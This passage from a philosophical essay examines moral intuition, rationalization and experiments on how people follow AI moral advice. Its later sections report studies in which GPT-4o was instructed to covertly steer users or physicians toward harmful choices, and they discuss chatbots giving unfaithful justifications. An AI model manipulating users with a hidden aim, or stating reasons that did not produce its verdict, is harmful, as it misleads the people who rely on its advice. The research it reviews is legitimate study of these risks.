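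In a third study, 14 of 53 students counted as having no reason to condemn the siblings, because they believed the act was harmless and also thought that breaking a moral norm is wrong only if it hurts someone. Four of the 14 had nevertheless said that the act was not OK. In follow-up interviews, one of the four resolved this inconsistency by withdrawing her verdict, and another by giving up the principle about harm. A third said he had only been reporting what society thinks, which left one dumbfounded student out of 53.

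McHugh, McGann and colleagues, in *Reasons or Rationalisations*, object that accepting a reason someone offers doesn't show that your judgment rests on it. In their example, Pat doesn't want to go swimming because changing and drying off is too much effort. His friend adds that a surfing competition will have made the beach crowded, and Pat says, "Yeah exactly!" He accepts the reason, but he had already decided without it. Similarly, when a model states a reason, that doesn't show that its judgment rests on it.

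An online study of 502 people gives good evidence for this objection. Of the 125 who finally said that there was nothing wrong with what the siblings did, 66 had also expressed a belief that Royzman's team would have counted as a reason to condemn it. McHugh's team therefore counted people as having a reason only if they had also mentioned it themselves. Anyone who appealed to harm also had to apply it consistently, for instance by condemning boxing and contact sports. By this standard, 345 people had no established reason, and 69 of them (20%) chose the answer "It's wrong but I can't think of a reason".

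The boxing test seems too strict. Someone can worry about what incest does to a family without objecting to rugby, and McHugh and colleagues allow that people may hold narrower principles about harm. Their earlier paper, *Searching for moral dumbfounding* (McHugh, McGann and colleagues, 2017), found dumbfounding rates of 16% and 20% in two samples when only an admission of having no reason counted, and 24% and 32% when bare assertions such as "it's just wrong" also counted. Dumbfounding probably occurs, but much less often than Haidt's interviews suggested, and the rate depends heavily on what researchers accept as a reason.

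A judgment can be right even if the person making it can't give a reason for it. McHugh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Just wrong?*, suggest that people learn to classify taboo acts as wrong without discussing why, because people dislike talking about them. A child may learn in the same way not to eat a certain mushroom. The child can't defend the rule but may still be right, provided the rule came from someone who knew which mushrooms were poisonous.

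### When the speaker chooses the premises

If readers have to judge moral premises by how plausible they seem, anything that distorts their sense of plausibility will distort their judgments. Hilary Kornblith makes this point about rationalizers in "Distrusting Reason" (1999). In a passage that Schwitzgebel and Ellis quote, he says that many arguments depend on subtle appeals to plausibility, and that a rationalizer's motive affects what seems plausible to him. Such a person can check every step of his argument honestly and still go wrong, because his motive has distorted the sense of plausibility he relies on to check it.

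A small distortion in judging each premise can change the verdict on the whole argument. Suppose an argument has five independent premises, and a fair judge would give each an 80% chance of being true. The chance that all five are true is 33%. Someone whose wishes raise each estimate to 90% will put that chance at 59% and think the argument more likely sound than not.

A listener who doesn't share the speaker's motive has an advantage, because the premises have to seem plausible to him as well. But he hears only the premises the speaker chose, in the speaker's wording. "Relatives may revise an agreement" sounds more reasonable than "relatives may go back on their word", although both describe selling to the stranger in the laptop case. The speaker also picks the examples. The principle that harmless, consensual acts are never wrong looks obvious after a few examples of eccentric hobbies,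 but much less obvious after Haidt's story.

Royzman's interviews show how strongly framing can affect an honest listener. Ten of the students had offered reasons of their own that were unrelated to harm, such as that incest is inherently immoral. The interviewer's statement that no harm had occurred didn't answer those reasons, yet seven of the ten then said they had no strong reason. The researchers concluded that the interview had changed what the students were willing to say but hardly what they believed. Similarly, a user who can't answer a chatbot's argument may have a good objection but think it irrelevant because the chatbot has framed the question as one about money.

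Looking inward for signs of bias is little help, and Schwitzgebel and Ellis warn that people who find none may become more confident that they are being objective. Kornblith's own doubts have grown since 1999, and in *Don't Think Twice* (2019) he argues that human thinking is nothing like how it seems to us when we deliberate. If he is right, asking again whether a premise seems plausible may only repeat the original mistake.

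A better test applies the premise to cases the speaker didn't choose. Suppose an aunt agrees to rent the user a room, he gives up his flat, and she then lets the room to a stranger who offers more. No money has changed hands between the aunt and the user, so by the chatbot's rule she has done nothing wrong. If he finds that absurd, he has a reason to reject the rule, and that reason doesn't depend on the laptop, the $100 or anything the chatbot wrote.

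Another good sign is that a premise still seems true when its conclusion is unwelcome. The philosopher Peter Singer argues that people ought to prevent something very bad if they can do so without giving up anything of comparable importance, and that well-off people should therefore give away much of what they have. Schwitzgebel and Ellis suspect that few of the philosophers he convinced had wanted to be convinced, since most would have preferred to go on enjoying restaurant meals with a clear conscience. Their wishes can't easily explain why his premise seemed true to them.

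### The wisdom of repugnance

The bioethicist Leon Kass thinks that people should sometimes trust their revulsion over an argument they can't refute. He first made the case in a 1997 magazine article against human cloning. In the longer version, *The Wisdom of Repugnance* (Kass, 1998), he admits that revulsion is not an argument and that people now calmly accept some things that once repelled them. But in crucial cases, he writes, repugnance is "the emotional expression of deep wisdom, beyond reason's power fully to articulate it".

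Kass's evidence is a list of acts that nearly everyone abhors, including incest between father and daughter, even with consent, eating human flesh, and mutilating a corpse. He doubts that anyone can give an argument that fully accounts for the horror of these acts, but says this doesn't make the horror suspect. He is more suspicious of people who try to explain why incest is wrong by citing only the genetic risks. Haidt's interviewers ruled out that explanation when they pointed out the contraception, and Kass would say that the students were right not to change their minds.

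Kass also treats widespread revulsion as initial evidence that something is wrong, and he puts the burden of proof on anyone who calls it timidity or superstition. He then tries to express some of the wisdom in that revulsion, arguing, for example, that cloning would confuse a child's identity and turn having children into a kind of manufacture. Other people can assess these claims whether or not they feel any revulsion.

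BioEdge's *Yelping at the yuck factor* reports critics' reply that public policy should rest on reason, not on responses that evolved to protect people from things like spiders. Kass's own concession that some past revulsion was mistaken is a bigger problem for him, because people then need a way to tell wise revulsion from the rest, and the strength of the feeling doesn't provide one. Many white Americans once felt revulsion at marriages between black and white people, and could have described it in Kass's words. Kass also sets a very high standard for arguments. Even if nobody can say everything that is wrong with murder, the fact that it deprives the victim of the rest of their life is already a good argument against it.

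A more modest version of Kass's view seems right. Revulsion can be evidence, because people sometimes notice that something is wrong before they can say why. How strong that evidence is depends on what tends to cause the revulsion, so anyone who relies on it has to seriously consider where it comes from.

### Discrediting intuitions by their origins

Singer and the psychologist Joshua Greene have used such questions to attack a whole class of intuitions. Their main example is a runaway trolley that is about to kill five people. Most people think it acceptable to turn the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person, but wrong to push a large man off a footbridge to stop it with his body. In "Ethics and Intuitions" (2005), Singer explained the difference by evolution. For most of human history people could kill only at close range, by hitting, pushing or strangling, so they developed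 a strong aversion to doing that. Nobody could kill by throwing a switch until very recently, so people have no comparable aversion to it. His argument is roughly this:

(1) People judge pushing the man to be worse because it resembles the only kind of violence that their ancestors knew.

(2) It makes no moral difference whether a way of killing was available to our ancestors.

So the intuition that pushing is worse is no evidence that it is worse.

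The same reasoning seems to apply to Julie and Mark. An aversion to incest protected our ancestors' children from inherited disease, but contraception removes that risk, so the revulsion may be responding to a danger that isn't there. This explanation may be incomplete, however, because Royzman's students worried about the siblings' relationship, which contraception doesn't protect. In the third study, their doubts about the relationship still predicted disapproval after the researchers controlled for disgust, while disgust no longer clearly predicted disapproval after they controlled for those doubts.

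Greene compares moral intuition to a camera's automatic settings. They work well in familiar conditions, but for an unusual scene the photographer needs manual mode, which in ethics means explicit reasoning, usually about consequences. He thinks that philosophers who defend duties, such as the duty not to push the man, are often rationalizing an emotional reaction. According to Schwitzgebel and Ellis, he supports this with the experiment in which the order of dilemmas influenced philosophers' judgments and then the principles they endorsed. The experiment is good evidence that philosophers adapt principles to their judgments, but it doesn't show that only defenders of duties do so. A philosopher who dislikes rules could just as easily rationalize a preference for counting consequences.

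The philosopher Selim Berker replied to both Singer and Greene in "The Normative Insignificance of Neuroscience" (2009). He argued that the science adds nothing to their argument, which depends entirely on a claim like premise (2), a moral judgment reached by reflection alone. Someone who thinks pushing is worse, perhaps because it uses the man's body as a tool, can reject the argument without disputing the facts about evolution. Greene accepts that he needs a moral premise, but thinks an uncontroversial one can be enough. For example, if research shows that a defendant's race affects jurors' verdicts, hardly anyone will demand an argument that it shouldn't. This defence works well for race but less well for pushing, because the two sides disagree about whether the way of killing matters.

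Others object that the evolutionary explanation would also discredit judgments Singer needs. Natural selection would have favoured creatures who thought that pain and death were bad, and Singer relies on those judgments when he counts five deaths as worse than one. Guy Kahane argued in "Evolutionary Debunking Arguments" (2011) that such arguments are hard to confine to the intuitions their proponents dislike. Singer had expected this objection and answered that the judgment that five deaths are worse than one doesn't appear to be a product of evolution in the same way. He and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek later added that natural selection should have made people favour their relatives, so it can't easily explain the belief that everyone's good counts equally. Even if it can't, religion, trade or education might, and Singer would then have to show that those causes are more likely to lead to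 true moral beliefs.

### One standard for arguments and intuitions

Critics of the sibling intuition often say people should ignore it because it is only evolved disgust. Defenders of a chatbot's unfaithful argument say people should judge it only on its merits, whatever caused it. Anyone who says both has to explain why an intuition's cause counts against it if rejecting an argument because of its cause is a genetic fallacy.

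The best explanation is that a reader can inspect an argument's steps but can judge an intuition only by its source. This fits the inference in the sibling argument, though it may not fit the moral premise. Anyone can see that the conclusion follows from the premises, regardless of who wrote them or why. A reader can also look for evidence about whether such acts harm families. But he may find nothing to inspect in the principle that harmless, consensual acts are never wrong. If he derives it from something more general, such as the claim that morality exists only to prevent harm, he has to ask why he believes that. At some point he will probably accept a claim because it seems true, which is also why most people condemn Julie and Mark.

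The appeal of the principle has causes too. Royzman and colleagues describe an earlier study in which Haidt asked people in the United States and Brazil about acts such as cutting up an old national flag to clean a bathroom. Students and other well-off people in Philadelphia tended to see nothing wrong with these acts as long as nobody suffered, while poorer people, especially in Brazil, condemned them. So whether harm seems to be the only thing that matters depends partly on where someone grew up and how much money they had. If disgust discredits the verdict on the siblings because it has nothing to do with moral truth, a critic can object that upbringing and wealth have nothing to do with moral truth either.

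Defenders of the principle can answer that it fits hundreds of ordinary cases, whereas the verdict on the siblings is a judgment about one. This counts in the principle's favour, but the support comes from intuitions about those cases, so nobody can use it to show that intuitions are worthless. The siblings may also be the first case to test the principle properly, just as a black swan in Australia refutes the rule that all swans are white even if the rule fits every swan in Europe.

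Intuitions are easier to inspect than the explanation implies. A person can offer one as evidence, as Schwitzgebel and Ellis recommend, and other people can then question its reliability. A reader can also vary the story, much as researchers vary a prompt, by imagining that the siblings grew up apart and met as adults, or that neither has any other family. If his verdict changes when the danger to the family disappears, he was probably responding to that danger. If his verdict stays the same even when he changes details that ought to matter, it starts to look like a reflex.

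In the comments on Schwitzgebel and Ellis's blog post about rationalization, a commenter thought that distrusting reasoning might make it hard to object to people who rationalize. Schwitzgebel answered that he also worried about intuitions on controversial questions, and that someone who distrusts both reasoning and intuition risks ending up with no moral beliefs at all. He recommended admitting that a belief is intuitive and then asking whether intuition is likely to be reliable in such cases, and he mentioned Greene's camera as a model. This seems workable because nobody has to trace every belief to its cause. A reader needs to worry about causes only when the only support for a claim is that it seems true, and he has a particular reason to think it would seem true to him even if it were false.

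By this standard, a user who has his own grounds for the chatbot's moral premise needn't care why the chatbot found it plausible, or whether a chatbot can find anything plausible. But if his only ground is that the premise seems true to him, he should ask why it does, since the reason may be the chatbot's wording or his own hopes.

Suppose he reads the argument for taking the $300, can't find a flaw in it, and still feels uneasy. He might dismiss the unease as fear of a family row, but he could test that by imagining that his uncle will never find out about the other offer. He should then test the rule that relatives may revise a sale until money changes hands by imagining that the laptop and the extra $100 belong to a neighbour he has never met. If he would still feel uneasy about selling, and the rule no longer appeals to him, he has good grounds for trusting the unease over the argument.

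## How people respond to reasons in AI moral advice

The reply that an unfaithful justification can be judged on its merits assumes that readers will make some effort to test its reasons, for example by applying a rule about promises to a rented room or a neighbour's laptop. Researchers can check this by removing the argument from the advice and keeping the verdict. If readers judge advice by its reasons, the verdict alone should persuade fewer of them.

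### Pushing the man, with and without an argument

Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, ran this test in May 2023 with the footbridge case, in which pushing a man to his death would save five people. They used two real ChatGPT answers, one advising for the push and one against. For half the participants, they cut the argument and kept the recommendation word for word. They told some participants that the answer came from ChatGPT and others that it came from a moral advisor. The results cover the 1,269 people who could afterwards identify the advisor and the advice.

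| Source and form of the advice | Approved of pushing, when advised to push | Approved of pushing, when advised against |
|---|---|---|
| Moral advisor, with argument | 75% | 18% |
| Moral advisor, no argument | 78% | 19% |
| ChatGPT, with argument | 70% | 27% |
| ChatGPT, no argument | 77% | 23% |

The advice had a very large effect, but the researchers detected no further effect from adding an argument. In three of the four comparisons, the recommendation was slightly more persuasive without one. The largest gap, between 70% and 77%, could easily be due to chance. A rough calculation from the group sizes suggests that ChatGPT's argument for pushing may have reduced agreement by as much as 16 percentage points or increased it by as much as 2, so it is unlikely to have helped much.

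Participants noticed the arguments, rating ChatGPT's advice as more plausible with one (3.95 on a scale from 0 to 6) than without one (3.29), but an argument made them no more likely to follow the advice. Krügel and his colleagues think that a dilemma is distressing and any advice offers an easy escape, so people follow the advice first and justify doing so afterwards. Their evidence is that, among participants who followed the advice, those who thought it came from ChatGPT gave their adviser less moral authority than those who thought it came from a moral advisor, yet found the identical text more plausible. On this account, the ChatGPT group made up for the adviser's lack of authority by deciding that its advice was good.

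That would be post hoc justification by the reader, but there is a simpler explanation. Someone who thinks little of chatbots may follow one only when its advice already seems plausible. The people who followed ChatGPT would then include more who liked the advice from the start. The researchers reply that plausibility could have come first only if their random assignment had failed. But random assignment makes only the full groups comparable, not the people within them who chose to follow the advice.

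### Good advisers, bad advisers and fortune-telling squirrels

Landes and colleagues ran three studies using everyday dilemmas, including the one about the laptop and the uncle. In the first, 189 people in the UK judged six dilemmas after reading a short argument by GPT-4o for either the selfish or the unselfish option. Some believed the advice came from GPT-4o, and others that it came from Frederick Shields, a fictional adviser with a PhD in philosophy. On a 100-point scale, answers were about 13 points closer to the selfish option after selfish advice than after unselfish advice. The supposed adviser made no significant difference, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable.

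The second study gave people a stronger reason for distrust. The 490 participants first answered a dilemma about either the laptop or a used car. They then put their own questions to "AdviceAI", which was GPT-4o instructed to give either good or useless advice. When one participant asked how to handle teammates who weren't doing their share, the useless version recommended daily interpretive dance sessions and at least three varieties of potted plant. Everyone then read one of the sensible passages from the first study, attributed to AdviceAI, and answered the dilemma again.

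Participants rated the quality of AdviceAI at −33 on a scale from −50 to 50 when it gave useless answers, compared with 38 when it gave good ones. But its advice on the dilemma was no less persuasive after useless answers. The effects of selfish and unselfish advice differed by about 24 points after good answers and 29 points after useless ones. The difference between these two figures is within the margin of error, and the published figures suggest that the useless answers weakened the advice by at most about 5 points.

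The results so far seem to support the merits reply, because people appear to have judged the advice itself rather than its source. The third study tested whether the reasons were responsible for this response. AdviceAI first gave all 663 participants good answers, then recommended the selfish option. One group read the same reasons as before. A second read the recommendation without reasons, padded to the same length with a neutral restatement of the dilemma. A third read absurd reasons, for example that laptops can become sentient and might feel underappreciated at $200, or that fortune-telling squirrels favour the higher price.

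The bare recommendation moved answers 7 points towards the selfish option, and good reasons did not move them significantly further. Absurd reasons moved them 7 points the other way. The researchers hadn't predicted this backfire and treat it cautiously.

Reasons may still matter somewhat, even though they did not move people significantly further. The published statistics imply that advice with good reasons moved people by about 10 points. Its true advantage over a bare recommendation could be between roughly −1 and 7 points, and 7 points would double the effect. The footbridge results make an advantage that large less likely, because the arguments in that case seemed, if anything, to make the advice less persuasive.

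### Advice that seems good enough

Landes and his colleagues conclude that people follow a recommendation unless something in it looks wrong. They compare this to the way people use AI to draft a routine email, glancing over the result to check that it won't cause trouble. This very loose check catches something as odd as the squirrels, but an unfaithful argument is rarely so easy to spot. The claim that relatives may revise a sale until money changes hands is a bad argument, but it sounds reasonable. The study had no group that read an argument like that, so it doesn't show how many people would have caught the mistake.

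Participants may also have weighed reasons that the text didn't give them. Everyone knows that $100 is useful and that an uncle might be hurt. A bare recommendation to sell for more could remind readers that the money is useful, and they could then judge that reason for themselves. The padding even repeated both prices. Good reasons would then add little because participants already knew them. Most participants said that the advice hadn't affected their answer and denied that a recommendation alone was a reason to change it, which fits this explanation. But people are unreliable at reporting what influenced them, as with the shoppers who explained their choice of stockings by the knit.

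The difference matters for an argument that Landes and his colleagues make about bullshit, in Frankfurt's sense. They accept that a language model has no concern for truth, and argue that this is irrelevant to a reader who judges its reasons for himself. Their argument can be set out like this:

(1) If a reader changes his mind because he has judged the reasons for himself, his new belief rests on his own judgment.

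(2) A speaker's indifference to truth doesn't make the reader's judgment any worse.

So the speaker's indifference gives him no cause to doubt the new belief.

Premise (2) is safe for someone like Sonja, the biologist who found a real mistake in her paper because of Rahij's joke, since she could check her own draft. It is less safe when the speaker chooses which considerations the reader hears. The argument also covers only readers who judge the reasons, and the third study suggests that many people don't. The merits reply is still useful advice about how to read, but it should reassure a developer much less. If most users accept the verdict and skim the argument, their beliefs depend mainly on whatever produced the verdict, and the usual objections to moral deference also apply.

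An adviser's record seems to matter more when people choose whom to ask. According to *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, people at first preferred the AI's advice in 27% of dilemmas. That share rose to 47% once they had seen how good its advice was, and to 53.7% when the researchers hid the source. A chatbot with a reputation for unfaithful reasons might therefore lose users but still influence those who keep using it.

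### Advisers with a hidden aim

Unlike in these experiments, the adviser in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) had a secret purpose. *PNAS* published a version of the study in September 2026. Each of 233 participants considered three hypothetical situations, either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. Participants rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

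A neutral version of the adviser had instructions to help. A manipulative version had instructions to steer the participant towards one harmful option, which scored 100 points. Either of the other harmful options scored 50, and the best option scored nothing. A third version had the same aim and a list of psychological tactics. Both manipulative versions are extreme cases of unfaithfulness, because their instructions fixed the recommendation before the participant typed anything.

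Participants switched to a harmful option in 28.3% of purchase decisions with the neutral adviser (the paper's abstract gives 35.8%) and 61.4% with the manipulative one. Adding the tactics made no real difference (59.6%). For emotional problems, the three rates were 12.8%, 42.3% and 41.5%. The manipulative adviser also made people less likely to switch to the best option, which they did in 5.3% of purchase decisions, compared with 31.7% with the neutral adviser.

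Of the participants who discussed purchases with the manipulative adviser, 86.8% called it helpful, and only 13.2% mentioned signs of an ulterior motive. When the adviser had the list of tactics, 28.9% mentioned such signs, so the list seems to have made the ulterior motive easier to spot.

Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports from the journal version that the hidden aim multiplied the odds of preferring the worse option by 5 to 8. The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* (2026) reported this as people choosing badly five to eight times more often, which is a different claim, because odds compare the number of people who do something with the number who don't. If the share of people who choose badly rises from 28.3% to 61.4%, their number roughly doubles, but the odds quadruple.

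The experiment shows how rarely people detect a hidden aim. No adviser gave a recommendation without arguments, so the experiment can't show whether the arguments or the recommendations alone persuaded participants. The products were also imaginary and unbranded, so participants couldn't look up reviews as real shoppers would.

Expertise may not protect people much from misleading AI advice. In *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026), 225 physicians worked through cases in their own field with an AI that secretly steered them towards harmful decisions in one condition and correct ones in the other. Physicians' decisions were harmful 49% of the time when the AI steered them towards harm and 2% of the time when it steered them towards correct decisions. Of the 190 physicians who made at least one harmful decision under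 the influence of the harmful version, 141 reported nothing unusual about the AI, and only two physicians suspected systematic steering.

The closest match to an unfaithful argument that may still be good comes from data analysis. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 specialists analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. At each of several decisions, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent favoured, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. The specialists, who didn't know about the coin, went along with the agent on 86% of the analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

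Both options were defensible, so no single choice was necessarily a mistake. But when the researchers asked the specialists to justify their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15% mentioned the agent at all. Some of them may have been persuaded. Those who had simply gone along with the agent were giving unfaithful reasons of their own, and a colleague reading their report could not have traced the choice back to a coin. The uncle could end up in the same position as that colleague if the user repeats the chatbot's three premises to him as the user's own reasons for keeping the promise.

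### When the evidence does the persuading

Research on conspiracy theories suggests the opposite. *Just the facts* reports an experiment with 1,297 participants that tested when GPT-4 can talk people out of a conspiracy belief. The AI still changed minds when participants knew that this was its aim, when they had to debate it, and when it only supplied information without trying to persuade. It failed when it had to persuade without presenting counterevidence. Participants who felt persuaded overwhelmingly credited the AI's rational, evidence-based approach.

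Who is speaking seems to matter as little in conversations about conspiracy theories as it does in moral advice. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* reports an experiment with 955 people in which the conversations reduced belief equally well whether participants thought they were talking to an AI or a human expert. But false content can also persuade people, as *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports.

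Removing the content makes a conversation about a conspiracy far less persuasive but leaves moral advice as persuasive as before, most likely because the evidence about the conspiracy was new to the believer. Someone who thinks the moon landings were faked may never have heard why the astronauts' photographs look the way they do, whereas the laptop's owner already knows about the promise, the price and his uncle. If this explanation is right, moral advice should be more persuasive when its reasons include facts the person doesn't already know. For example, "Your uncle has already given away his old computer" should persuade more people than another sentence about trust and integrity.

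People also differ in how firmly they already hold a view. A conspiracy believer has a firm view and probably distrusts official verdicts, so a chatbot's verdict without reasons carries little weight. Someone facing a dilemma may be undecided and glad of any answer. Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, found some support for this. For each of two trolley cases, they showed 130 people a ChatGPT argument against the judgment each had just given, and about a third reversed their judgment each time. People who had been less confident were more likely to change their minds, while general trust in AI made no difference. However, no group received disagreement without an argument, so the study can't separate the effect of the arguments from the effect of being contradicted.

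Moral reasons might also have more influence in longer conversations. In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026), 124 people discussed 20 dilemmas with a version of GPT-4o that argued either from duties or from consequences. The two groups' moral leanings then differed by nearly a standard deviation in the expected directions, and two weeks later, without the model, by between half and three-quarters of one. The researchers conclude that participants had internalized the arguments, but the follow-up used the same dilemmas, so people may partly have remembered their earlier answers. Memory is a weaker explanation for the results of a second experiment, which found effects on views about public policy. Both versions of the model gave reasons, so the study doesn't show whether people who heard only verdicts would have shifted just as far.

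The two experiments that removed the reasons were narrow. Krügel and his colleagues used one dilemma and answers that ChatGPT wrote in December 2022. The third study by Landes and his colleagues used two dilemmas, four-sentence texts and a version of GPT-4o from August 2024. Today's models can argue better and for longer, and they can respond to what each user says.

Changing a rating on a slider is also easier than giving up money. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants discussed a real donation with a chatbot or another person, or had no discussion. Participants found the chatbot more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human adviser, but neither adviser changed their donations. A user who tells a chatbot it's right about the promise may still sell the laptop to the stranger.

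### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies told participants that the stated reasons hadn't produced the advice. The closest is DiGiuseppe and Robison's *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (2026). Its 2,144 American participants each held a view that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control works as its supporters hope. Before ChatGPT tried to change their minds, some read a warning that its training data favoured the political party they opposed.

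Agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.20 points on a five-step scale without a warning and by 0.86 with the strongest warning, so the warning removed only 28% of the effect. Participants who had read it wrote more and argued more, and the researchers found little sign that they had dismissed the AI or stopped paying attention. The warning appears to have made them argue back harder. However, it may have worked by stirring up party loyalty, which the laptop's owner has no reason to feel.

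Other warnings have failed. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* reports that a writing tool with biased suggestions shifted users' views on topics they wrote about, such as the death penalty, even when they were told about the bias before or after writing. This may not apply to chatbots, because an autocomplete suggestion becomes part of the writer's own sentence, while a chatbot's argument is still visibly someone else's.

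A direct test could start from the third study by Landes and his colleagues. Participants would judge the laptop dilemma, read advice with good reasons or with none, and judge it again. Half of each group would also learn that the model had reversed its verdict when the user expressed the opposite wish, and that any reasons it gave had left this out. The researchers could make this true by using answers that really did flip. The results would help to show how people use advice:

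| How participants use the advice | Effect of the disclosure on advice with good reasons | Effect of the disclosure on a bare recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| They judge the stated reasons for themselves | Little change | Little change, since it hardly persuaded them anyway |
| They defer unless something looks wrong | Much less persuasive | Much less persuasive |
| The recommendation prompts them to think of their own reasons | Little change | Little change, and it still persuades them |

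People who read the disclosure learn both that the reasons were unfaithful and that the verdict was unreliable. To separate the effects of the two, researchers could tell another group that the model had settled its verdict before writing its reasons, but had kept to the same verdict whatever the user wanted. If people discount that advice just as heavily, they are reacting to the unfaithfulness itself. A further group should read the weak argument that relatives may revise a sale until money changes hands. A useful disclosure would make people reject that argument more often without making them less likely to accept the good one.

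Such an experiment would have to be large. The published statistics from the third study imply that individual changes of opinion had a standard deviation of about 22 points. Suppose the disclosure reduced the effect of a bare recommendation by 4 points more than it reduced the effect of advice with good reasons. An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting that difference would need about 950 people in each of the four main groups, or 3,800 in all, not counting the extra groups.
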